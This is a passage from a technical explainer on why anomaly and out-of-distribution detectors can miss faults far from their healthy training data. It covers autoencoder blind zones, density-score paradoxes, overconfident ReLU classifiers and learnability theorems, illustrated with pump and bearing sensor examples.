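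In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for a better indicator than the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the 128 values in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull of the training images in this compressed space, so Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that the networks interpolate after all.

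Balestriero and colleagues had already raised an objection to that conclusion. Compressing data to fewer dimensions can make extrapolation look like interpolation. They took the corners of cubes in eight or more dimensions, where no corner lies inside the hull of the others, and flattened them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the resulting pictures, many corners appeared to lie among the rest.

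Whichever side is right, the study also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes better than position inside or outside the hull. The comparison was possible because, with sixteen numbers instead of eight, about half the test images fell outside the hull. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while images outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. The pattern was less consistent for the networks that performed worst.

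Some engineers use the hull of the training data as a safety limit. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes this practice in optimisation, where a program searches for the best input to a learned function and might choose one for which the function is badly wrong. Restricting the search to the hull prevents the worst of these errors. With a hundred or more variables, the restriction may exclude too much, and one proposed remedy is to enlarge the hull by a margin.

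Distance gives a guarantee only together with a limit on how fast the true relation can change. Suppose that a model is accurate to within $\epsilon$ at the edge of its data, that the true value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that the model's prediction changes by at most $M$. At a distance $d$ beyond the edge, the error is then at most

$$\epsilon + (L + M)\,d.$$

Suppose the bearing model is accurate to 1 °C at 70 percent load, and its prediction rises by half a degree for each percentage point above that. If the true temperature can rise or fall by up to two degrees per point, the error could be as large as 3.5 °C at 71 percent load and 38.5 °C at 85 percent, which is too wide a margin to reveal most faults. The two-degree limit cannot be derived from the readings below 70 percent, so it has to come from someone who knows how the cooling system behaves at higher loads.

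## Why can an anomaly score miss a fault far from the training data?

An autoencoder's anomaly score can miss a fault far from the training data because nothing in the training makes the reconstruction error large on unfamiliar data. A reading very far from the healthy data can even score lower than a healthy one. Engineers who use autoencoders nevertheless count on the score to rise outside the training range. If it always did, a monitor that cannot predict a healthy reading at 85 percent load would still be useful, because the operator would know to take a closer look.

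### Points on the learned plane

The problem is easiest to prove for principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest method that compresses and rebuilds data. PCA finds the $d$ directions along which the healthy data vary most and keeps only a reading's position along them. Let the columns of $V$ be these directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. If $x$ is a row of sensor values with their averages subtracted, then $xV$ is its compressed form and $xVV^T$ is the rebuilt reading. The score is the mean squared difference between $x$ and $xVV^T$.

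Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, revisited a 1988 argument by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp. Take any row $c$ of $d$ numbers and form the point $a = cV^T$, which lies on the plane that the directions span. Since $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a.$$

PCA rebuilds this point exactly, so its score is zero, however large the numbers in $c$ are. Moving $a$ outwards within the plane, starting from the outer edge of the projected data, takes it far from every healthy reading at once. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance from $a$ to any healthy reading is at least the distance from $a$ to that reading's projection, which can grow without limit.

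The proof also applies to linear autoencoders, whose layers only multiply and add. At its best fit, such a network compresses the input with $VC$ and reconstructs it with $C^{-1}V^T$, where $C$ is an invertible matrix, so the product of the two matrices is again $VV^T$.

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same bearing always agree during healthy operation, so the training data lie on the diagonal between (1,1) and (2,2) in arbitrary units. PCA with one component fits the line through these points, and the anomaly score is the mean squared reconstruction error. The reading (50,50) lies on the line and scores 0. The reading (1.7,1.3) is reconstructed as (1.5,1.5), with each value off by 0.2, and scores 0.04. A slight disagreement between the sensors therefore gets a higher anomaly score than a bearing at 25 times its highest healthy reading. An ordinary limit alarm on either sensor would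 catch the overheated bearing.

### Autoencoders with non-linear units

An autoencoder with a ReLU unit can still miss a fault far from the training data. If its single compressed number is $h = \text{relu}\big((x_1+x_2)/2\big)$ and its output is $(h,h)$, it reconstructs both the healthy diagonal and (50,50) perfectly. It reconstructs (−50,−50) as (0,0), which is a large error, so it misses faults in only one direction along the diagonal. Bouman and Heskes expect larger ReLU networks to behave similarly, because their outputs continue in straight lines beyond the training data.

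Bouman and Heskes generated healthy data in two dimensions: one cloud of points, two separate clouds, and a noisy parabola. They trained autoencoders that compress each point to one number, then mapped the reconstruction error over the surrounding area. With ReLU units and a single cloud, the autoencoder reconstructed points almost perfectly in a zone well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the area the healthy points occupied. The parabola produced even larger zones. With two clouds, a zone also appeared in the gap between them.

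Sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, did better. On the single cloud, the network's output followed the data to their ends and stopped there. With two clouds, however, the error along a band between them was lower than for many healthy points.

The researchers then trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. They searched possible pairs of numbers and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. After training on the digits 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

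The network's own decoder produced these images after a deliberate search, so they do not show how often a real fault would land in a blind zone. The blind zones also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. An operator with no recorded faults therefore cannot tell from a network's good performance on healthy data whether it has a dangerous blind zone. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on the monitor.

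### States between two regimes

Gaps between clusters matter because most machines have several healthy regimes. Suppose a station runs one of its two pumps at a time. Healthy flow readings lie between (5,0) and (10,0) when pump A runs, and between (0,5) and (0,10) when pump B runs. A linear model that reconstructs (10,0) and (0,10) exactly must also reconstruct their sum, (10,10), even though the station never runs both pumps together.

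Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) proved the general result in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that a linear model that preserves every regime also preserves every combination of them, which they call join blindness. A linear model that compresses the readings further, to a single number, makes the opposite error. It cannot rebuild both pumps' readings, so some healthy readings score high. A non-linear network could in principle keep to the two separate lines, but a training objective that counts only errors on healthy data does not penalize it for including the space between them.

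Apartsin and Aperstein prefer density scores because an autoencoder may reconstruct such improbable in-between states well. They compared the two kinds of score on their three test plants: WADI, which distributes water; SWaT, which treats it; and HAI, which simulates several linked processes. The faults were deliberate attacks on the plants. The researchers labelled an attack window difficult if every sensor's average in it stayed within its usual range. The table gives the AUROC on the difficult windows, averaged over five training runs.

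| Score | WADI | HAI | SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error, plain autoencoder | 0.425 | 0.757 | 0.939 |
| Rebuilding error, USAD (paired autoencoders) | 0.305 | 0.477 | 0.867 |
| Rebuilding error, TranAD (transformer network) | 0.325 | 0.444 | 0.867 |
| Density, one model for the whole plant | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.960 |
| Density, separate models for groups of related sensors | 0.796 | 0.849 | 0.969 |

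On WADI, all three reconstruction scores fell below 0.5, so an attacked plant usually appeared more normal than a healthy one. The density models work on the compressed data, and on HAI and SWaT their scores also include some reconstruction error.

To isolate the cause, the researchers also made 1,000 artificial WADI states, each the average of two healthy windows from different regimes. The autoencoder rebuilt these states better than real healthy data, giving an AUROC of 0.08, while the density score separated them from healthy data with an AUROC of 0.72. Averaging also smooths out noise, which probably makes these states easier to rebuild, so 0.08 may exaggerate how badly the autoencoder would do at detecting real faults between regimes.

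The evidence is strongest for HAI, where the 167 difficult windows came from 26 attacks and the density model led the plain autoencoder by 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.16. WADI had only 19 difficult windows, and all 38 in SWaT came from one attack. A stricter definition of "difficult", excluding windows with an unusual spread or trend in any sensor as well, reduced the HAI results to 0.675 for density and 0.604 for the autoencoder. Rebuilding error is sometimes the better score. Used alone on SWaT, it reached 0.965 and density reached 0.952, because the attacks there caused large departures from healthy behaviour.

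### High density for unfamiliar data

Density scores can also fail, because a model may assign a higher density to unfamiliar data than to data like its training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that calculates an exact density for each image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, the standard measure, where a lower value means a higher density, the CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of density model gave the same ordering, and averaging five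 Glow models did not change it.

Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the training data. They have roughly the same average pixel values but vary less around them. The same can happen with sensors. Suppose 100 independent sensors each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in healthy operation. The density score of a reading is then

$$-\log p(x) = \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100} x_j^2.$$

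Healthy readings score about 50 above the constant, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the data logger fails and every channel freezes at its average, the sum is zero, so the score equals the constant, about seven standard deviations below the healthy average. A monitor that sounds an alarm only at high scores will miss this failure.

A typicality test, which flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, would catch the frozen logger. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections, including ratios of two densities and adjustments for image complexity.

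### Why a perfect density would not be enough

One might blame these failures on imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the difficulty remains when the model is exact, because density depends on how one chooses to write down the data. If a reversible function $f$ converts a reading $x$ to another scale, the new density is

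$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose a healthy pump spends equal time at every speed between 40 and 100 percent of its maximum. The probability density is then 1/60 per percentage point of speed, and no speed in that range looks unusual. Now suppose the engineer records power instead, which rises with the cube of speed. Each additional point of speed adds about 0.48 points of power at 40 percent speed and about 3 points at full speed. The density per point of power is therefore about 0.035 at 40 percent speed and 0.0056 at full speed. Full speed now looks 6.25 times as rare as 40 percent speed, even though the pump has not changed and each recording can be calculated from the other.

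Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of scale can put the readings in any order of density. Another can make the density equal everywhere, so that neither density scores nor typicality tests can detect anything. Engineers don't choose units to mislead their monitors, but the usual units don't guarantee that faults will have low density either. Anyone who relies on a density score is assuming that faults have low density on the scale in use.

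Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain what is missing. Let $p$ be the density of readings from the training distribution, $q$ the density of readings from some other source, and $\pi$ the share of readings that come from that source. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reading $x$ comes from the other source are

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

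Let $p$ be the density of the training data and $q$ the density of the unfamiliar data. Their ratio does not depend on the units, because changing the units divides both by the same factor. But a density model supplies only $p$. To calculate the ratio, someone has to specify $q$, which means guessing what the unfamiliar data will look like.

A more accurate model of healthy data can be a worse detector. In an example by Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones an equally wide curve centred on 2. The exact density of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Shifting the model's centre far to the left raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score then increases with the value, which happens to be the direction in which the unfamiliar values lie. The researchers saw a similar effect on real photographs,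 where detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the training images less well. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained image models detected unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, later found that the paradox was rare in tabular data, the form in which most sensor readings arrive. They tested a density network on 47 data sets, and counted a data set as showing the paradox only if most other methods beat the network by a clear margin. The network's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer variables and weaker correlations between them.

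These results are encouraging for machines with a few dozen sensors, but less so for raw vibration signals, in which each value depends strongly on its neighbours. Kim and colleagues also trained on half of each data set's normal data and tested on the other half and the anomalies, so their figures do not measure what happens when a healthy machine moves to a new load.

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) matched the best existing methods on images by computing density scores from the output of a pretrained network instead of from pixels. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the result depends on the choice of representation, but it does not show which representation will suit an unknown fault.

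### Confident classifiers

An operator who does have records of faults can train a classifier to distinguish, say, a healthy pump from one with a leaking seal. It seems natural to treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar data. The classifier calculates a number $f_k(x)$ for each class and converts these numbers to confidences:

$$\text{confidence in class } k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

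*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for ReLU networks this confidence approaches 100 percent along almost every direction away from the data. Each $f_k$ eventually follows a straight line, so the gap between two classes keeps growing unless their slopes are exactly equal. If the gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the confidence in the leading class is 73 percent at a distance of 10, 99.3 percent at 50 and 99.995 percent at 100. A pump in a condition nobody has recorded could therefore get a near-certain diagnosis of "healthy".

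The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. The networks described earlier whose predictions drift towards a constant become less confident on unfamiliar images. Confidence still often fails on images for a different reason. Li and colleagues point out that it measures how sure a network is about which known label applies, and a network can be sure even when the input is unfamiliar. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using confidence thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images.

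Scores based on distance between a network's internal features can also miss such faults. The same researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A distance score based on its features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required the features that separate dogs from cats. Likewise, a classifier that can recognise a leaking seal from pressure alone need not retain the vibration pattern of a cracked shaft.

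Larger models and more training data helped, but slowly. Even for the largest network in the study, a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate their features. Ensembles treat disagreement between several models as uncertainty, but as the familiar data accumulate, the models increasingly agree, even on inputs where uncertainty should be high.

### Repairs and their costs

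Some fixes limit what an autoencoder can rebuild. A memory module stores typical healthy patterns and makes the network build its output from them, so for the input (50,50) the network would output something near (2,2). According to Bouman and Heskes, the module severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild healthy data and complicates training. Larger errors on healthy data also require a higher threshold, which makes the monitor miss small faults. Sigmoid units avoid the straight-line extrapolation, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

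Another approach adds a density score for the compressed numbers. On the bearing's diagonal, the compressed form of a reading is in effect the average of the two sensors. For (50,50) the average is 50, far outside the healthy range of 1 to 2, so the density score detects the fault that the rebuilding error misses. For (1.7,1.3) it is 1.5, within that range, so the monitor still needs the rebuilding error. Combining the two is hard. In a test with one trained model on WADI's difficult windows, Apartsin and Aperstein's density term had an AUROC of 0.663 alone, which fell to 0.494 when they added the rebuilding error. They now include that error only if it stays stable on healthy data held out from training. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that combines an autoencoder with a density model averaged 0.647, the second-lowest of the fourteen results.

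The autoencoder's training can also change. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) trains the network so that its rebuilding error rises where the density of the training data falls. If this succeeds completely, the score becomes a density score and inherits the dependence on scale. Yamaç and colleagues instead add artificial disturbances to healthy readings. For a healthy reading $s$, its disturbed version $\tilde{s}$ and the network's output $\hat{s}$, training reduces

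$$D(\hat{s}, s) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha D(\tilde{s}, s) - D(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\big),$$

where $D$ measures distance. The first term pulls the output towards the healthy reading. The second pushes it away from the disturbed one, by a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance and with the chosen factor $\alpha$. The guarantee they prove holds only near the disturbances used in training, so the engineer has to anticipate the directions that faults will take.

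A similar remedy for classifiers is to train them to be unsure about artificial or unrelated inputs. Hein and colleagues used noise images and found that confidence also fell on some real images from other collections. When Li and colleagues used unrelated photographs, detection improved on most of their tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images dropped by more than 10 percent. For a monitor, the equivalent would be worse diagnoses after a harmless change of conditions.

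The most direct fix is to measure a reading's distance to the training points. The reading (50,50) is 68 units from the nearest healthy point and (1.7,1.3) is only 0.28 away, so this measure correctly ranks (50,50) as more anomalous. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier built from such distances gives all classes nearly equal probability once an input is far enough from the training data. However, the monitor must store and search a representative set of healthy readings, and the distances depend on the units and the choice of sensors.

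A fault that affects only a few sensors is also harder to detect when the distance includes many. With 100 independent sensors of standard deviation 1, the squared distance between two healthy readings averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. A fault that shifts one sensor's reading by five standard deviations adds only 25 on average, less than the ordinary variation. Restricting the distance to the relevant sensors would help, but Li and colleagues found that the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. A healthy pump at 85 percent load is also far from its training data, so a large distance does not prove that there is a fault.

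## When can novelty be detected from normal data alone?

Every anomaly score described so far misses some kind of unfamiliar reading, so theorists have asked whether any method trained only on healthy data can be guaranteed to detect novelty. Without assumptions about the novelty, no method can, however many healthy readings it receives. But if an engineer knows that novel readings are at least a minimum distance from healthy ones, a very simple method works, and a short calculation gives a sufficient number of healthy readings.

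### The formal problem

Researchers call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection: deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe it with two distributions. Healthy readings come from $D_{in}$ and novel ones from $D_{out}$. During training, the method receives independent samples from $D_{in}$ and none from $D_{out}$. In use, the readings come from the mixture

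$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,D_{in} + \alpha\,D_{out},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of novel readings. From its training sample, the method has to produce a rule that accepts each new reading as healthy or rejects it as novel. The total error of the rule is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in} + \alpha\,R_{out}.$$

$R_{in}$ is the share of healthy readings that the rule rejects (false alarms), and $R_{out}$ is the share of novel readings that it accepts. Suppose 10 percent of readings are novel, and a rule rejects 2 percent of the healthy ones and accepts 30 percent of the novel ones. Its total error is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.048$. A monitor that never sounds an alarm would have a total error of only 0.1, so when novelty is rare, a low total error doesn't show that a monitor can detect it.

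The healthy and novel distributions are both unknown, but the method's designer may be able to rule out some possibilities. A world is a pair of one healthy and one novel distribution. Detection is learnable for a set of worlds if a single method can, in every world in the set, get as close as desired to the best possible rule with a probability as high as desired.

Learnability can be uniform or, in a weaker form, non-uniform. With uniform learnability, the permitted error $\epsilon$ and the permitted chance of failure $\delta$ determine one sample size that is enough in every world. An engineer could then decide how long to record a pump before knowing anything about it. With non-uniform learnability, the method still stops after finitely many readings and meets the same limits on error and failure, but the number of readings depends on the world and has no upper limit across the set of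 worlds. For example, a pump with three speed settings needs a shorter recording than one with 300, and if nobody knows how many settings there are, no length fixed in advance is sure to be enough.

### A finite sample fits many worlds

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, proves several impossibility theorems. The simplest concerns healthy and novel data that overlap. Suppose healthy bearing temperatures are spread evenly between 50 and 65 °C and novel ones between 60 and 75 °C, so a third of each lies between 60 and 65 °C. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all readings is novel, accepting readings in this overlap as healthy adds $\alpha/3$ to the total error, and rejecting them adds $(1-\alpha)/3$. When 10 percent of readings are novel, accepting is better because it adds 0.033 instead of 0.3. When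 90 percent are novel, these figures swap and rejecting is better. The healthy training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so no method can choose correctly in both cases.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection is often not learnable even when the supports are disjoint, meaning that no reading can be both healthy and novel. Their theorem applies to classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For rules that accept a single interval of temperatures, the VC dimension is two, because no interval accepts 50 and 60 °C while rejecting 55 °C. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, where the training data include examples of both kinds, but it does not with healthy examples alone if the rules can accept an unlimited number of different readings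 and every reading is rejected by some rule in the class. Fang and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the AUROC, so the difficulty is not only in choosing a threshold.

For ordinary fully connected ReLU networks, one theorem shows that novelty detection is learnable when normal and novel data have disjoint supports only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but that helps little because fifty sensors with 4,096 levels each can produce about $4 \times 10^{180}$ different readings, and the theorem does not guarantee that a practical number of samples would be enough.

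The proof for disjoint supports relies on the limited class of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection remains impossible even when the method may use any rule and determine when it has enough data. Their argument compares worlds that produce the same sample.

Suppose a method has received 1,000 independent readings from a bearing. In world A, every healthy temperature between 50 and 65 °C is equally likely. In world B, healthy readings never fall within a band around 57.3 °C that covers one hundred-thousandth of the range. Readings that would have fallen there are at 80 °C instead, and every novel reading is exactly 57.3 °C. In world A, the chance that all 1,000 readings miss the band is $(1-0.00001)^{1000}$, or about 99 percent, so the method nearly always receives the same sample in both worlds. When the samples match, it must treat 57.3 °C the same way in both, although that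 reading is healthy in A and novel in B. More data does not help, because for any sample size there is a world whose band is narrow enough for the sample to nearly always miss. There is also a similar world for every other temperature in the range.

A bound on the error follows. Let $\lambda$ be the method's average error in the world where it does worst. In world B, accepting the novel temperature with probability $p$ costs $\alpha p$, so $p$ is at most $\lambda/\alpha$. The method accepts that temperature with practically the same probability in world A, and the same reasoning applies to every temperature between 50 and 65 °C. In world A it therefore accepts, on average, at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of the healthy readings and rejects the rest, which gives

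$$\lambda \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \lambda \;\ge\; \alpha(1-\alpha).$$

If half the readings are novel, every method has an average error of at least 25 percent in some world. If 10 percent are novel, the bound is 9 percent, barely below the 10 percent error of a monitor that never sounds an alarm. The argument puts all the novelty at one temperature to keep it short, but Garov and Chaudhuri note that it also works with spread-out distributions. The argument also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper, which implied that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever the class contains a perfect rule for every world. The class used here consists of rules that accept everything except one value, and its VC dimension is only one.

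The same obstacle appears in learning from positive examples alone, a problem that Balas Natarajan studied in 1987. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, point out that OOD detection with two classes amounts to this problem. They proved that a finite VC dimension is not enough here either, even for non-uniform learning, if the method has to return a rule from the given class. In a sequel, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) explain that a method can never tell from a sample whether an unobserved point is negative. They also proved that, for one class of rules on an enormous infinite set, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a method that makes no random choices can learn the class. This problem does not arise for digital sensors, which have a finite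 number of possible readings.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results start from a cautious rule that accepts a reading only if it is not novel in any world that could have produced the training sample. This rule never accepts a novel reading, so all its errors are false alarms. If the designer assumes only that the supports are disjoint, nearly every reading causes an alarm, because any temperature missing from the sample is novel in some world that fits the sample. Stronger assumptions exclude more worlds, so the rule can accept more readings.

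The table gives their results. The assumptions in the last four rows are in addition to disjoint supports.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the world? | Learnable with one sample size for all worlds? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the width of the healthy region has a known limit; otherwise no |
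| Smooth density for the healthy or the novel data, with known limits on its steepness | Yes | Yes, if the width of the healthy region has a known limit; otherwise no |
| Convex healthy region | Not in two or more dimensions | Only on a line |
| Convex healthy region, and healthy data with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even if the width has a known limit |

### The gap case on a line

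Suppose an engineer knows that novel bearing temperatures differ from every healthy temperature by more than a gap $\tau$. A detector can then accept any reading within $\tau$ of a training reading. With $\tau = 1$ °C and training readings of 52.0, 53.1 and 56.0 °C, it accepts everything from 51.0 to 54.1 °C and from 55.0 to 57.0 °C. A healthy reading of 54.5 °C causes a false alarm, but further training readings will eventually bring it within the accepted range. The detector never accepts a novel reading, however small the training sample, because a novel reading is more than 1 °C from every healthy temperature, including every training reading.

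To calculate how soon the holes close, suppose the engineer also knows that the healthy range is at most $R = 15$ °C wide, but not where it lies. All healthy readings are then within 15 °C of the first one, on a stretch of 30 °C. Divide this stretch into $M = 2R/\tau$ cells of width $\tau$. Once a single training reading falls in a cell, the rule accepts the whole cell. Cells that each contain less than $\epsilon/M$ of the healthy distribution contain less than $\epsilon$ together, so they can stay empty. Any other cell is still empty after $N$ independent readings with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon/M)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon N/M}$. Adding up at most $M$ such cells gives

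$$\Pr[\text{false-alarm rate} > \epsilon] \;\le\; M e^{-\epsilon N/M}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ if $N$ is at least $(M/\epsilon)\ln(M/\delta)$. The next table uses 5 percent for both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, with one reading every five minutes.

| Gap | Cells | Readings that are enough | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 6 | 575 | 2 days |
| 1 °C | 30 | 3,840 | 13 days |
| 0.1 °C | 300 | 52,200 | 6 months |

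Successive readings from a real bearing resemble one another, so the recording would have to be longer. Reducing the permitted false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent requires five times as many readings.

Adding sensors greatly increases the amount of data needed. In $n$ dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri's bound on the number of cells is $(2\sqrt{n}\,R/\tau)^n$. With $R = 15$ and $\tau = 1$, two sensors require up to 1,800 cells and about 378,000 readings, which take three and a half years to collect. Three sensors require up to 140,000 cells and almost four centuries of readings. This much data is sufficient but not always necessary. The calculation needs to count only cells that healthy readings can reach, and if the bearing temperature closely follows the load, most combinations of the two never occur.

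The guarantee also depends on choosing the distance correctly. Suppose healthy temperatures reach 65 °C and a fault produces 65.5 °C, but the engineer assumes a gap of 1 °C. Once the training data contain a reading of 64.5 °C or more, the rule accepts the fault. Collecting more training data makes such a reading, and therefore a missed fault, more likely.

If the gap is unknown, the operator can shrink the distance as data accumulate. This version of the rule goes back to *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support* (Devroye and Wise, 1980). According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the accepted region converges to the healthy support if the distance shrinks to zero more slowly than $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of readings and $n$ the number of sensors. With ten sensors and a million readings, $N^{-1/n}$ is still 0.25, and halving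 it takes about a thousand times as many readings. In any world with a gap, the distance eventually becomes smaller than the gap, and the rule no longer accepts novel readings. But the operator cannot tell when that has happened, so the method does not meet even the non-uniform definition, which requires it to stop with the promised accuracy.

Knowing the gap between healthy and novel readings, without a limit on the healthy range, gives only non-uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri derive this from their no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection. For example, a machine might have 300 possible settings, spaced far enough apart to respect the gap. Any 200 of them may be healthy, all equally common, and the other 100 are novel. After 100 readings, the method has seen at most 100 healthy settings, and it cannot distinguish the remaining healthy ones, of which there are at least 100, from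 the 100 novel ones. If it rejects every unseen setting, it raises false alarms on at least half the healthy readings, for an error of at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. If it accepts them all, it misses all novelty, for an error of $\alpha$. No method can have an error, averaged over the possible arrangements, below the smaller of these two values.

A longer recording would solve the problem for this machine, but another machine could have 3,000 settings, or 30,000. According to the theorem, no single sample size is enough if the set of worlds contains such examples of every size and allows any division of the probability among the settings.

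### Smoothness and convexity

A smooth density has much the same effect as a gap. Suppose the density of healthy temperatures changes by at most 0.02 for each degree. Because the supports are disjoint, this density is zero wherever novel readings occur, so it is at most 0.02 at 1 °C from the novel region. At most 1 percent of healthy readings can then lie within 1 °C of a given edge, so rejecting them all causes few false alarms. The method divides the range into small cells and accepts those with enough training readings. If the novel density is the smooth one, a cell needs only one training reading, because little novelty can occur so close to a healthy point. In both cases, the method requires knowing the limit on the density's steepness beforehand. The evenly spread temperatures of world A violate this limit because their density drops abruptly to zero at 50 and 65 °C.

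Convexity means that any point between two healthy points is also healthy. For a single measurement such as temperature, the rule is to accept everything between the lowest and highest training readings. If healthy temperatures vary continuously, the next healthy reading after $N$ training readings falls outside that interval with probability $2/(N+1)$, which is 2 percent when $N = 99$.

In two dimensions, knowing that the healthy region is convex is not enough to make novelty detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri consider healthy readings that lie almost entirely on the edge of a disc, with very few inside. The convex hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so nearly every new healthy reading falls just outside the hull. Accepting those readings would be risky, because a slightly smaller convex region that leaves out a sliver of the disc fits the same sample,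 and the novelty could be in that sliver. If the healthy data has a density, it can't concentrate on the edge itself, and detection becomes learnable. However, the data can still lie arbitrarily close to the edge, so no single sample size is enough for all cases.

### Benchmarks and real machines

These theorems seem at odds with practice, where OOD detectors do reasonably well on many test collections. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the data in those collections may have helpful properties, such as a gap. They also point out that the theory is based on a method's worst case, whereas nobody tests detectors on data picked to defeat them. An average-case analysis might give more favourable results. They concede, though, that their own conditions do not explain why detectors succeed across so many applications.

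Fang and colleagues likewise distinguish easy from hard benchmarks. Handwritten digits and photographs of textures differ in both content and style, so a gap between them is plausible. The photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much more alike and may overlap. It is still unknown whether detection is feasible in such cases, and they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

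A gap between healthy and faulty readings is plausible for a sudden failure, such as a broken sensor wire. It is less plausible for a seal leak that starts too small to affect any reading and slowly grows. The readings then change gradually from healthy to faulty, so there is a gap only if the operator decides to ignore leaks below a certain size. Healthy data cannot confirm the size of the gap, because it depends on novel readings that the data do not include.

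Additional data can sometimes replace the gap. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, note that positive examples alone are not enough to learn even a rule that divides a plane along a straight line. They add unlabelled samples from a second source, the reference distribution, and assume, in the simplest version, that no set of readings occurs in use more than $1/\sigma$ times as often as in the reference data. Every class of rules with a finite VC dimension then becomes learnable from a number of samples that grows roughly as $1/(\epsilon\sigma)^2$. Records from a large fleet of similar pumps could serve as reference data even if nobody had marked which pumps were faulty. But a fault that is new to the whole fleet breaks the condition, because it produces readings that never occur in the reference data.

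All the guarantees for learning from healthy data alone also assume that healthy readings follow the same distribution $D_{in}$ in use as in training. In the gap example, the rule may reject up to 5 percent of that distribution. If that 5 percent all comes from one rarely used load, and the operator switches to that load permanently, every healthy reading could cause a false alarm. At 85 percent load, a healthy pump's readings do not come from $D_{in}$, so even a detector that is perfect by the formal definition would raise an alarm.

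## Why does novelty not tell a fault from healthy change?

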